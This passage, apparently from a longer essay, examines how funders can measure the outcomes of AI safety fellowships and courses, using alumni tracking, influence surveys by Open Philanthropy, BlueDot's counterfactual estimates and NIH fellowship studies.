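The way Clay found people probably inflates the share working on safety. Someone who left safety for a bank has less reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile, and if they delete it, they disappear from the data. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship, and they would raise the share too if Clay counted them, because current fellows almost by definition work on safety.

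Funders also have to decide whether a second fellowship counts as a placement. If it does, a fellowship can report an excellent result for people who have not yet found a job. Clay found that 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one he was studying, with rates of 20.2% at ERA and 6.9% at MATS. He thought this looked inefficient, but a commenter disagreed, saying that some people may need six months of support to change careers when others need three.

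The same person can also appear in more than one programme's results. The rows for the nine fellowships add up to 665, 18 more than the stated total, probably because Clay listed some people under two programmes. He counted 13 people who had moved between GovAI and ERA alone, and a funder that added up the two programmes' placements could count them twice.

ERA's web page *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows and lists 27 alumni who are working to reduce risks from advanced AI. These are real outcomes, but ERA chose which successes to display, so the list can't give a placement rate. The list also goes out of date. For example, one alumna is listed at the Centre for the Governance of AI, while a longer profile higher on the page has her at Microsoft.

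### Asking the alumni

Funders can use surveys to ask people what work they do. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people replied (46%). Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two groups together to get 78%.

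Payroll data would mostly miss the 29%. Other answers contain details that would not appear on a tax form or in a job title. One person had an academic postdoc on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. A university counting its own doctoral students would reasonably count the second person too.

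Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS had first published 7%, based on five people, then corrected it because two of them had not finished the programme in time to be in the survey's scope and two others had answered in September 2024, after the data for the analysis closed. Including the two late answers would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argued that this would mislead, because other alumni had also answered late and it had not added them. That is fair, but leaving out two late answers cuts the share by two-thirds, which shows how much a rule about dates can change the result in a small sample.

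MATS also asked how the programme had helped people in job applications. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (49%), ahead of "legible career capital" (38%), which means things like a known programme on a CV that an employer can recognise without testing the applicant. The difference matters to a funder because a programme that mainly teaches people adds skill to the field, while one that mainly gives good people a credential may only change which good person gets the job.

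A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. A working page by MATS analyses 106 of them, but its written conclusions do not match its table. In the table, improved skills are the most common benefit, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. According to the conclusions, people name skills less often than connections and credentials. This is true only if one adds the last three counts together, and that total may include the same person more than once.

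The page's employment figures have more serious problems. The conclusions put the share working at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, but the table puts it at 83% or more in every cohort. The table also places between 50% and 100% of each cohort at frontier labs. In the most recent cohort, it places all 18 people at frontier labs and 94% of them at safety organisations. This is hard to believe because Clay found that most of those working in safety were at non-profits, and a coding error seems more likely. In addition, 63 of the 106 respondents came from the four latest cohorts and had had little time to leave the field. MATS warns that the survey heavily overrepresents engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound on its impact.

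MATS said in a recruitment post for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 80% matches both its 2024 survey and Clay's estimate, but the agreement offers limited reassurance because MATS alumni make up a third of Clay's data. People who have left the field are also probably harder to find by either method, so all the figures could be too high.

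### How much the missing people could change the answer

Selection bias is hard to correct, but an evaluator can work out the most damage it could do. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents with a good outcome, such as a safety job. The respondents with good outcomes make up *rp* of all alumni. Nobody knows about the remaining 1 − *r*. If none of them has a good outcome, the true share is *rp*. If all of them do, it is *rp* + (1 − *r*). The truth must lie somewhere in between:

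*rp* ≤ true share ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

Suppose 30% of alumni reply to a survey and 80% of those have safety jobs. The headline figure is 80%, but respondents with safety jobs make up 24% of all alumni (0.3 × 0.8). The true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 70% who didn't reply have safety jobs, to 94%, if all of them do.

| Case | Outcome known for | Share among those known | True share lies between |
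|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 80% in safety jobs | 24% and 94% |
| MATS 2024 survey, alignment work | 46% | 78% | 36% and 90% |
| MATS 2024 survey, capabilities work | 46% | 1.4% | 0.6% and 55% |
| ERA alumni list, assuming exactly 200 fellows | 13.5% | 100% | 13.5% and 100% |

In the capabilities row, only one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities, but the survey alone can't rule out that more than half of all alumni were. That is implausible, because it would require more than 90% of the people who didn't reply to have gone into capabilities, and people skip surveys for many ordinary reasons. The bounds give the range that the data support without any assumption about those people, and a funder can then argue openly for a narrower one.

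The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *r* whatever the respondents said, so an evaluator needs to know the outcome for 80% of alumni to narrow it to 20 percentage points. Surveying the same enthusiastic fifth of alumni again would not narrow it. The bounds also hold only if the answers are correct. They don't correct for a vague definition of safety work, so Clay's 80% would be a rough judgement even if he had found every alumnus.

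The easiest improvement is to combine the methods. After the 2024 survey, MATS said it was separately researching where each person had ended up, because that information is usually public. The response rate implies that about 85 alumni had not replied. If MATS found reliable profiles for half of them, it would know the outcome for 73% of alumni, and the gap would shrink from 54 points to 27. The evaluator could then write personally to the rest and ask only where they work and on what.

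Universities also struggle to get replies to their surveys. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026) covers 150 people who graduated from an online master's course in applied data science in 2025, and the school knew the outcome for 33% of them. The report suggests how little a general careers survey may capture, though it doesn't show where safety PhDs go, because these graduates were not doctoral students and their course wasn't about safety. If 80% of the graduates with known outcomes had a good one, the share for the whole class could be anywhere from 26% to 93%.

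An academic safety group should be able to do much better because it is so small. A supervisor usually knows where her last eight students went, and the Berkeley centre already publishes a list of alumni with biographies. A funder could almost eliminate non-response by asking each group for every leaver's name, dates, first job, current job and a sentence on their work. The group would also have to list people who left without a degree, since it is most tempted to omit them. There would still be disagreement about which jobs to count.

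### Whether a frontier-lab job is a good result

The disagreement is greatest over frontier labs. In the comments on Clay's analysis, one reader called the number of alumni at these companies the biggest unanswered question and asked how many now worked on capabilities. Clay offhandedly estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 fellows, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. His estimate doesn't separate people training larger models from those in policy, security or recruitment. He gave no figure for those on the safety teams.

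People who count these jobs as a benefit point out that frontier labs build the systems that need to be safe. A researcher there may be able to study a model before release and change how the company trains it, so on this view a safety-team job is close to the ideal placement. One MATS respondent was about to join Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it. The respondent hoped the work would inform safety research and company policies at Anthropic and elsewhere. Supporters can also make a weaker case for jobs on other teams, where an employee who understands the risks might notice a problem or persuade a colleague to take it seriously.

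The opposing view, held by the reader who questioned Clay, is that these companies are the source of the danger. On this view, a programme that sends them skilled people helps them build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare. Some critics would extend this objection to safety teams, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product, and a respected safety team helps a company hire and reassure regulators. By their reasoning, Clay's 4.5% is too low because it leaves out safety teams.

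A job can also count as neither a gain nor a loss if the company would otherwise have hired someone equally good right away, because the graduate's arrival then changes very little. Employment records cannot show what would have happened otherwise, but such a quick replacement is more plausible for a large engineering team with thousands of applicants than for a specialised safety role that few people can fill.

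We can use Clay's figures to estimate how much the disagreement matters, if we take them at face value and assume that his two groups don't overlap. For every 100 alumni, 80 work in safety and 4.5 work at frontier labs outside safety teams. If each of the 4.5 does as much harm as one safety researcher does good, the net benefit is equivalent to 75.5 safety researchers. To cancel the benefit, each would have to do about 18 times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. Someone who thinks a capabilities researcher does only a little harm can therefore mostly ignore the problem, but someone who thinks one very good capabilities researcher could speed up a dangerous technology for everyone might accept a ratio of 18 and conclude that the programme has no net benefit.

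The calculation becomes much less stable if the critic also objects to safety teams, because the people on those teams move from the 80 to the other side, and nobody can do the sum without knowing how many there are. A funder should therefore ask for frontier-lab placements separately, split into safety research, capabilities research and other work, and publish the weight it gives to each. These categories will overlap. When MATS asked alumni what they worked on, some on safety teams at these labs ticked both alignment and capabilities, and they may well have been right to. A form that allowed only one answer would have missed this overlap, so the funder should let people choose both and ask roughly how they divide their time.

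## What researchers say shaped their careers

Alumni tracking follows people after they leave a programme. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy instead asked people who were already doing work it valued, or seemed likely to, what had led them there. They could name a supervisor, a book or a conversation, so the funder could learn about influences that nobody would have thought to track.

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, an account of the 2020 survey, staff member Rose explains that the funder wanted to make better grants to support people like the respondents and increase their number. The funder treated the answers as one kind of evidence among many.

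### Whom the funder asked

The 2020 survey was open only to people Open Philanthropy invited. Most did, or wanted to do, longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-term future, often by preventing catastrophes. Invitees also had to know something about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Advisors in technical AI safety, biosecurity and other fields suggested names. As a demanding test for each name, Open Philanthropy asked whether the advisor would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being shut out of the field forever.

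Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. Many spent around three hours on the survey, in return for $200 for themselves or a charity. Non-response is a minor concern here, unlike in the alumni surveys, where it could have changed the results substantially. The choice of the 242 matters far more. Some advisors worked at organisations that the survey asked about, which the funder acknowledged as a possible source of bias. Leaders of several of those organisations also advised on the survey's design. The funder expected to have missed many people doing valuable work whom neither it nor its advisors knew.

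*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorts its respondents into fields that include biosecurity, government policy and building the EA movement, as well as AI safety. About 61% had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities, but only 39% (about 85 people) had a doctorate in any subject or were working towards one. Most respondents therefore had no doctoral supervisor to credit with shaping their careers.

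### Weighting people by the value of their careers

Open Philanthropy reasoned that the same help does more good if it goes to someone with a more valuable career, so it weighted each respondent by its best guess at how much good their career would do from a longtermist perspective. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. One advisor gave provisional weights to all 217 respondents, using their career histories, their plans and comments from people who knew them. Other advisors gave their own numbers where they disagreed, and the funder adjusted the scales and averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger.

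The weights depend on the funder's view of which work is valuable. Someone who thinks frontier labs do more harm than good might give some lab employees a negative weight, which would lower the score of any organisation that had helped them. Open Philanthropy recommended the weighted results only to readers who trust its judgement of people's careers, and also calculated unweighted results.

It also reran the analysis without the respondents who had weights of 25 or less, about 30% of the total, and the main results barely changed. Comparing the weighted and unweighted results is a better test, because the excluded respondents had little effect on the weighted results to begin with. The two sets of results differed moderately, but what helped many people had generally also helped those with the highest weights.

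People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, since they'd had more time to do impressive things. This works against university groups, because a student like Ines, from the earlier example, would probably have had a low weight during her doctorate, when she could best judge what her group was doing for her.

### Four ways to count an influence

The survey began with open-ended questions about what had increased each person's expected positive impact on the world, compared with people of similar ability and background. It later listed 34 influences connected with effective altruism: organisations, written works, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups. Open Philanthropy built four metrics from the answers.

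| Metric | What respondents did | Had they seen the list? | How the funder counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factor listings | Named the four things that had helped most | No | Share of all the things named |
| Free-text mentions | Wrote down anything important | No | Share of people who mentioned it |
| Impact points | Rated how much each of the 34 had helped or hindered them | Yes | Share of all net points |
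| Top influence listings | Picked the three that had helped most | Yes | Share of all the picks |

To calculate impact points, the funder scored "slightly helped" as 1, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, and the matching answers for hindrance as −1, −3 and −10. If someone chose more than one answer for the same influence, the funder averaged the scores. Someone who said that a forum had both slightly hindered and helped them would therefore contribute (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point, the same as someone who answered only "slightly helped", although their experiences were quite different.

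To get the weighted version, the funder multiplied each person's score by their weight, added up the results for each influence and divided by the total for all of them:

*share of influence i* = Σ(*weight* × *score for i*) ÷ Σ(*weight* × *score*) over all influences

Suppose Ines has a weight of 20 and says that a research centre helped her a lot. The centre gets 10 × 20 = 200 points. If a senior researcher with a weight of 200 says that his employer helped him but doesn't choose "a lot", the employer gets 3 × 200 = 600 points.

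The values 1, 3 and 10 also affect the ranking. An academic group usually helps a few people a great deal, while a website may help many people slightly. A group that helped two people a lot gets 20 unweighted points, and a website that slightly helped 15 people gets 15. If "helped a lot" were worth 5 points, the group would get only 10 and rank below the website. Open Philanthropy accepted that people might disagree with its scale. It thought all four metrics had flaws and recommended giving them about equal weight.

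### The 2020 results

The influences that did well on several metrics were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs conferences), local and university EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. The Future of Humanity Institute is the only research institute on that list, so an academic body can do well in such a survey. But the respondents included people associated with the institute, so some of its credit may have come from its own staff.

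The gaps between influences were smaller than the funder had expected. It had thought a few efforts might be more than 100 times as impactful as others, but the highest-scoring of the 34 influences received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total.

I would not read this as evidence that funders can worry less about choosing between grants.

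The funder picked the 34 efforts because it expected them to matter, so the list probably left out most of the efforts that achieved nothing. The scale also treats an influence that changed someone's whole life as worth only ten slight ones. And the scores don't account for cost, so a programme with a fortieth of the points would be better value if it cost a hundredth as much.

The ranking also depended on whether the funder asked respondents to pick from a list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the two metrics that used the list, but 13th or 15th on the two that didn't. Local EA groups came first or joint first without the list, and fourth or seventh with it. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% gave inconsistent answers. When picking from the list, they chose an organisation, work or discussion group that they had left out of their top four factors, and passed over one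 that they had included.

The funder trusted the prompted answers less, because people who see an organisation's name may answer whether they like it rather than whether it influenced them. But it noted that a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking in the prompted answers. Respondents knew that the funder was running the survey and that it could see who had written each answer, and some may have been crediting it for grants to other organisations on the list. Leaving out the list doesn't entirely remove this problem, since respondents knew from the start who was asking.

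Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* provides a partial check on Open Philanthropy's results, because it was not limited to invited people and had about ten times as many respondents. Respondents most often said that personal contacts (38.7%), the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%) and GiveWell (32.1%) had helped them have a positive impact, and 25.6% named EA groups. The prominence of 80,000 Hours and local groups is therefore not just a result of whom Open Philanthropy invited. But both surveys drew on the effective altruism movement, so their results may not apply to researchers outside it, such as a machine learning professor who came to safety through a colleague's paper.

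### The "university groups" of 2023

The 2023 survey covered 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising newcomers. Asya reports that when respondents listed their top four influences without a prompt, 60% named at least one programme or organisation her team was funding. University groups came first. The table shows the leading entries and those most relevant to academic research.

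| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 5 | 2% |

The 25% figure is for student groups, not university labs. Open Philanthropy's breakdown of the groups in the 2020 survey lists Yale EA as an example of a university group, and a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited. The accounts that Asya collected in 2026 fit this reading. Adam Kaufman, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, described joining a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student club where he made most of his close friends. He thought the club had probably made a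 real difference to his career. Having safety researchers on campus may help a club like this, but the survey counts the resulting influence as the club's.

The published table does not list the Berkeley centre or any other university lab devoted to AI safety. The smallest entries have five mentions, so a few people may still have named such a lab.

The Future of Humanity Institute's nine mentions may understate its influence. Bostrom founded the institute and Ord worked there, but the table lists their writing separately. If a funder credited their books to the institute, its total could be as high as 33 people, or 10%. It would be lower if some people named more than one of the three.

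The 60% figure should also be treated with caution. Asya warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building. People found through a programme are more likely to name one. She also warns that respondents may have had the funder's programmes in mind because the funder was asking. She says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

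### What the surveys miss about academic groups

If Ines's supervisor changed her career, she may well name the supervisor and leave out the group. In the 2020 survey, specific people got roughly 30% of the credit when the funder compared them with organisations, written works and discussion groups. The funder partly addressed this problem when respondents named 80,000 Hours' coaching, by giving half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. A funder could split credit between supervisors and their groups the same way, but an equal split would be arbitrary, since Ines might have learned far more from the other students than from her supervisor.

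A researcher might leave out her doctorate because the survey told people to avoid listing things such as going to university if most of their peers had done the same. Someone whose classmates nearly all went on to a PhD might think the degree too ordinary to mention, even if her particular research group was the reason she chose safety. The instructions did ask people to include anything they were unsure about, which should have reduced such omissions.

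Employers have an advantage in surveys like this over groups that people leave. OpenAI scored well on the weighted metrics and substantially lower on the unweighted ones. Open Philanthropy attributed the difference to OpenAI's employees, who tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. It put OpenAI in a second tier of influences, whose scores depended more on the metric. Once its best graduates have left, a university group benefits in this way only if they remember to credit it. The survey also took place before several OpenAI employees left to form Anthropic, and some of them might have answered differently a year later.

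A more basic problem is that the surveys include very few people who considered the field and turned away. Suppose 20 of a student club's 1,000 members enter the field and credit the club, while 10 of a research group's 20 students enter the field and credit the group. The club gets twice as many mentions, although only 2% of its members entered the field, compared with half of the group's students. A survey that leaves out the 980 club members and 10 students who went elsewhere can't reveal either percentage. Even with both percentages, funders could overestimate the group's influence, because it may have admitted students who had already decided to enter the field.

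Rose described the 2020 data as primarily about success stories and expected it to reveal less about what drives people away. He defended the small sample by arguing that people like the respondents are rare, so the 217 were a substantial share of everyone the funder could have asked. He also thought an influence on just five of them was worth knowing about, because the funder expected so much good from each career. These arguments are reasonable for a funder looking for promising leads, but they don't help one that wants to know how often a programme works.

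Ideas are even harder to trace. The company engineer who changed one project after hearing Ines describe a problem would have no reason to list her talk among the four great influences on his life. Others may use a concept every day without knowing which group developed it. Open Philanthropy did count smaller influences in its free-text metric, and written works got 20–30% of the credit among the types of influence on its list. It also checked the open answers for any common influence connected with effective altruism that its list had missed. The closest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which was important to only a few people. But this check can only find influences that people remember.

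Researchers may also misremember what shaped their careers. Open Philanthropy asked respondents at what age they would have liked to discover effective altruism, and saw two reasons to doubt their answers. Respondents might want to look like ideal members of the movement, and they might remember their younger selves as thinking more like they do now than they actually did. Open Philanthropy still found the answers informative after allowing for both. The same doubts apply to a researcher who now works on safety and recalls that a particular seminar was the turning point.

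The timing of the surveys also put the academic groups at a disadvantage. Rose thought that most of the effects reported in the 2020 survey had happened between 2015 and 2018, when the Berkeley centre was new and few of its students had finished. The 2023 survey mainly covered effects from 2020 to 2022.

Despite these faults, asking researchers what influenced them can correct the impression an alumni list gives. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Asya that he had spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Berkeley centre. Either academic institution could list him as a very successful alumnus. But he called his work at the Future of Humanity Institute "kind of useless impact wise", and said the Berkeley internship had suffered because it was remote, with an eight-hour time difference, and didn't suit him. He also said the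 year as a whole had shown him that he could help and had realistic job options. Counting him as a placement would give each institution too much credit, but they might get none if he were asked only for his top four influences.

### How the funder used the results in 2026

Asya used both surveys to argue that more people should work on capacity building. Her team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmakers. She once split her time between capacity building and grants for technical safety research, then moved to capacity building full-time because she thought it was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks technical grantmaking has much better opportunities than in 2021, but that people still greatly underrate capacity building.

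Her case rests on the multiplier argument for recruiting an equally talented friend, which we can write as a simple inequality. Let *t* be the share of your career that you spend on recruiting, *p* the chance that you cause your friend to join, and *q* the value of your friend's career in the field relative to yours, after subtracting the good they would have done elsewhere. Recruiting is better than doing the work yourself if

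*p* × *q* > *t*

If you spend one year of a 40-year career trying to recruit a friend into the field, and your friend's career would be worth as much as yours, you need only a 1 in 40 chance of success to break even. The argument appeals to so many people because the chance required is so low.

Asya offers the surveys as evidence that *p* is high enough, because so many people doing valuable work credit deliberate efforts to recruit or train them. But the 60% is the share of successful people who named a programme, so it does not estimate *p*, which depends on everyone the programme reached and on what they would have done without it.

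The same survey result can reflect very different gains. In an invented example, ten staff spend a year running a programme for 1,000 people. Fifty of them enter the field, and 30 of those name the programme as a top influence, which gives the same 60%. If only three of the 30 would have stayed out of the field without it, and each works for 40 years, the programme has gained 120 years of work for ten years of staff time. If advanced AI arrives so soon that only the next five years matter, the gain falls to 15 years, which is much closer to the staff time spent.

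In the comments on Asya's post, one reader made a similar point about time and expected many newcomers to lag behind AI systems in research ability. Another asked whether the time left before advanced AI should affect the choice between capacity building and direct work. Asya answered that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year. That reply is more convincing for short programmes than for doctorates. A group that trains students over five years would have to justify itself partly by the research those students do during their training.

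Another commenter objected that capacity building had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it might have done more harm than good if those companies are counted. Asya answered that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies should also credit it for the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks, without which she thought the world would be worse off. The surveys can't settle this disagreement because the funder chose respondents for the good it expected them to do, so it would probably not have invited someone whose recruitment led to harm.

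Asya also suggested that many new hires at large safety organisations could do more good by founding or joining capacity-building ones, though she admitted that she had no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know how many of those people would be capable of it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt agreed that people underrate capacity building, but put more emphasis on researchers doing it alongside their research, because he thought each helped the other. Professors with doctoral students already do something close to this. Asya acknowledged that research can also attract people by showing that there is important work to do. Those newcomers may never have met the group that did the research.

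## Estimating what would have happened anyway, and dividing the credit

When researchers credit a course or a supervisor with shaping their careers, a funder still has to work out what those researchers would be doing without that help. AI safety programmes that attempt this usually ask their participants or judge from the participants' earlier plans. Science funders have a stronger method, which is to follow the applicants who nearly got in.

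### A course with 123 alumni in the field

BlueDot Impact offered 342 people places on its 2022 AI alignment course and estimated from their applications that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. After surveying alumni in January 2024 and searching their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs, it found 123 working on safety roughly full time. BlueDot gives this as 37% of the cohort, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

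BlueDot then divided the increase of 105 people based on their applications. Of these, 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had intended a different career or hadn't planned one. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 did next and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. However, in its closing summary, BlueDot makes this claim about all 20.

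The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. The cost per success depends on which people BlueDot counts:

| Who counts as a success | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now working on safety | 123 | £1,200 |
| The increase since the course began | 105 | £1,400 |
| People who would not be there without the course | 20 | £7,500 |

The gross figure is therefore six times the counterfactual one. If "most of the 20" means only 11 people, the ratio rises to 11, and each changed career cost almost £14,000.

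The best feature of this method is that people wrote down their plans before the course, so BlueDot didn't have to rely entirely on their memories. But it treats those plans as a good prediction of what would have happened without the course, and they could be wrong in either direction. People applying for a course on AI safety have a reason to say they want a career in it, and many who plan to enter a competitive field never do, so some of the 85 may owe their careers to the course. That would make 20 too low. On the other hand, ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety then without BlueDot's help.

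BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it did not know who was doing the reading or attending each session, so it can't check whether the people who took part most also changed most. The 123 could include people who accepted a place and rarely attended.

The 20 make up 16% of the alumni working on safety, not far from the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's alumni as a whole. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, offers another rough comparison. The consultancy Arb Research, which the camp commissioned to assess it, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became researchers. BlueDot's 20 are 6% of the people it offered places. Arb had less reason to flatter the camp than the camp's own staff would, but the camp was still its client. Arb also cautioned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some who became researchers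 may have done so without the camp.

An academic group could also record plans in advance. Once a doctoral student has been admitted, the funder could ask her what she expects to work on and what she would have done if the group had turned her down. The answer would take a few minutes to write, and the funder could keep it until she leaves. Asking after admission is better because an applicant has a strong reason to tell the group what it wants to hear.

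### Following the people who nearly got in

A written plan is still only a guess about what a researcher would have done without the grant. A funder can also look up what happened to rejected applicants with similar records, since their careers show roughly what happens without it. No AI safety programme appears to have published such a comparison, but economists have made several for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research.

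Panels of scientists score applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships. If the NIH funded applicants strictly in order of score until the money ran out, the last person to get a fellowship would barely differ from the first to miss out. Across many such pairs, any later difference in their careers would be due to the fellowship. Economists call this design regression discontinuity. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) used it on these fellowships and found that a fellow published about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of about 20%.

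However, the NIH doesn't fund people strictly by rank. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, learned from interviews with NIH staff that each institute also weighs its own scientific priorities and the quality of the training on offer. About one application in eight got a decision that didn't match its rank. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, had already warned that, for this reason, regression discontinuity does not fit many science-funding schemes.

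Heggeness and colleagues used matching instead. They dropped the weakest applications, which had practically no chance of funding, leaving 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008. They paired fellows with unfunded applicants who had similar scores. Stricter versions also required both people to have applied to the same institute at a similar time and to be similar in age, degree and other characteristics. The researchers then compared whether people won any NIH research grant at least four years after applying, and whether they won an R01 or its equivalent, the NIH's most prestigious grant for scientists who lead their own research.

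| Who is compared | Fellows' advantage in winning any research grant | Fellows' advantage in winning an R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows and all unfunded applicants | 13.0 points (25.6% against 12.6%) | 10.4 points (19.2% against 8.8%) |
| Fellows and competitive unfunded applicants | 10.1 points (26.6% against 16.5%) | 8.2 points (20.4% against 12.2%) |
| Fellows and matched unfunded applicants | 4.0 to 6.3 points | 2.6 to 4.6 points |

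About a third to a half of the original 13-point gap between fellows and rejected applicants remains after matching. The rest arose because the NIH had picked people who were likely to do well anyway. A funder that compared its fellows with everyone it rejected would therefore have overestimated the fellowship's effect by a factor of two to three.

These estimates can also be used to calculate the cost of producing one additional R01 winner. An effect of 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points means that the NIH had to fund between 22 and 38 people to get one more winner. A two-year fellowship cost up to $120,000, so the total was between $2.6 million and $4.6 million. The net cost to the public was lower, because many of the rejected postdocs would have drawn salaries from other government grants, and the fellows also did research during their fellowships.

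The range depends on how the researchers matched people. When Heggeness and colleagues used a smaller, better balanced sample and matched on score alone, the advantage in winning any research grant fell to 1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, put the same advantage at 6.3 to 8.2 points. The fellowship seems to have helped, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

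Matching also can't remove differences that the researchers didn't see. NIH staff read the whole application, while the researchers had only a score and some facts about each person. If staff could pick out the more promising of two people with the same score, matching would attribute the effect of that promise to the fellowship. Heggeness and colleagues thought any such differences were small. This has some support, because Ginther and Heggeness found that reviewers' scores predicted who would become an independent researcher better than staff discretion did.

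Another difficulty is that rejection changes people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH research grant. Those who missed received an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years, but the gap disappeared over the following five. They were more likely to leave the NIH system permanently, yet as a group they later outperformed the narrow winners. Someone who narrowly missed a grant is therefore an imperfect stand-in for someone who never had the chance to apply. If rejection drives good people out of AI safety, a fellowship will look better partly because it harmed the people it rejected. If rejection makes people more determined, the comparison will understate the fellowship's value.

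Finally, the result applies to people near the cutoff. A funder deciding whether to add five places can use it directly. It is less informative about the strongest fellows, who may do by far the most valuable work but would also have found it easiest to do that work without the fellowship.

### Why 30 fellows are too few

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which paid for the doctorates of machine learning researchers, looks well suited to this method because many more people applied than it could accept. The table draws on Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) and the corresponding grant records for 2019, 2020 and 2021.

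| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 |
| **Total** | **30** | **More than 1,130** | **$7,170,000** |

The 2021 row needs a correction. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was supporting four fellows with $1,000,000, but it profiled five. Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1,300,000, which fits the profiles. A class of 11 followed in 2022.

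The funder accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, so there should have been plenty of good near misses. Suppose it followed the 30 fellows and the 30 best applicants it turned down, and that half of the second group later worked on AI safety. With *n* people in each group and a base rate of *p*, the smallest gap that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

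*gap* ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 30, this is 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 30) = 0.36, or 36 percentage points. The funder could count on noticing a difference only if about 86% of fellows worked on safety, compared with 50% of the near misses. The NIH fellowship had an effect of around 4 to 6 points. Detecting an effect of 6.3 points from the same base rate would require almost 1,000 people in each group, which would take about 130 years at seven or eight fellows a year.

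A disappointing result from 30 fellows would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the fellowship worked. Several programmes could get a larger sample by combining their data. With 1,000 accepted applicants and 1,000 near misses between them, they could detect an effect like the NIH's, provided that they all defined a safety job in the same way and had permission to use old applications for research. But this would measure only the programmes' average effect, so a funder of one programme still wouldn't know whether it was better or worse than the rest.

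It is also unclear what outcome to measure. When a commenter on an online forum listed the fellows among early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine, who worked on technical AI grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that most of them were not. The commenter answered that the reasons for funding them must then be different. The grant records support her. Open Philanthropy selected people partly for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research, but gave them a broad mandate to decide which research would be most valuable. Noam Brown and Aidan Gomez were working on other problems when they won their fellowships, Brown on systems that beat people at poker and Gomez on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Others, such as Dan Hendrycks, were already working on safety.

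An evaluator who counted fellows in safety jobs would class Hendrycks as a success, though he had chosen the subject before the money arrived. Someone who began to take the risks seriously and built that concern into other research would be classed as a failure. It would be better to record each applicant's topic at the start, then compare how far fellows and near misses had moved towards safety. This would also make better use of a small sample, since people's starting points explain some of the differences in where they end up.

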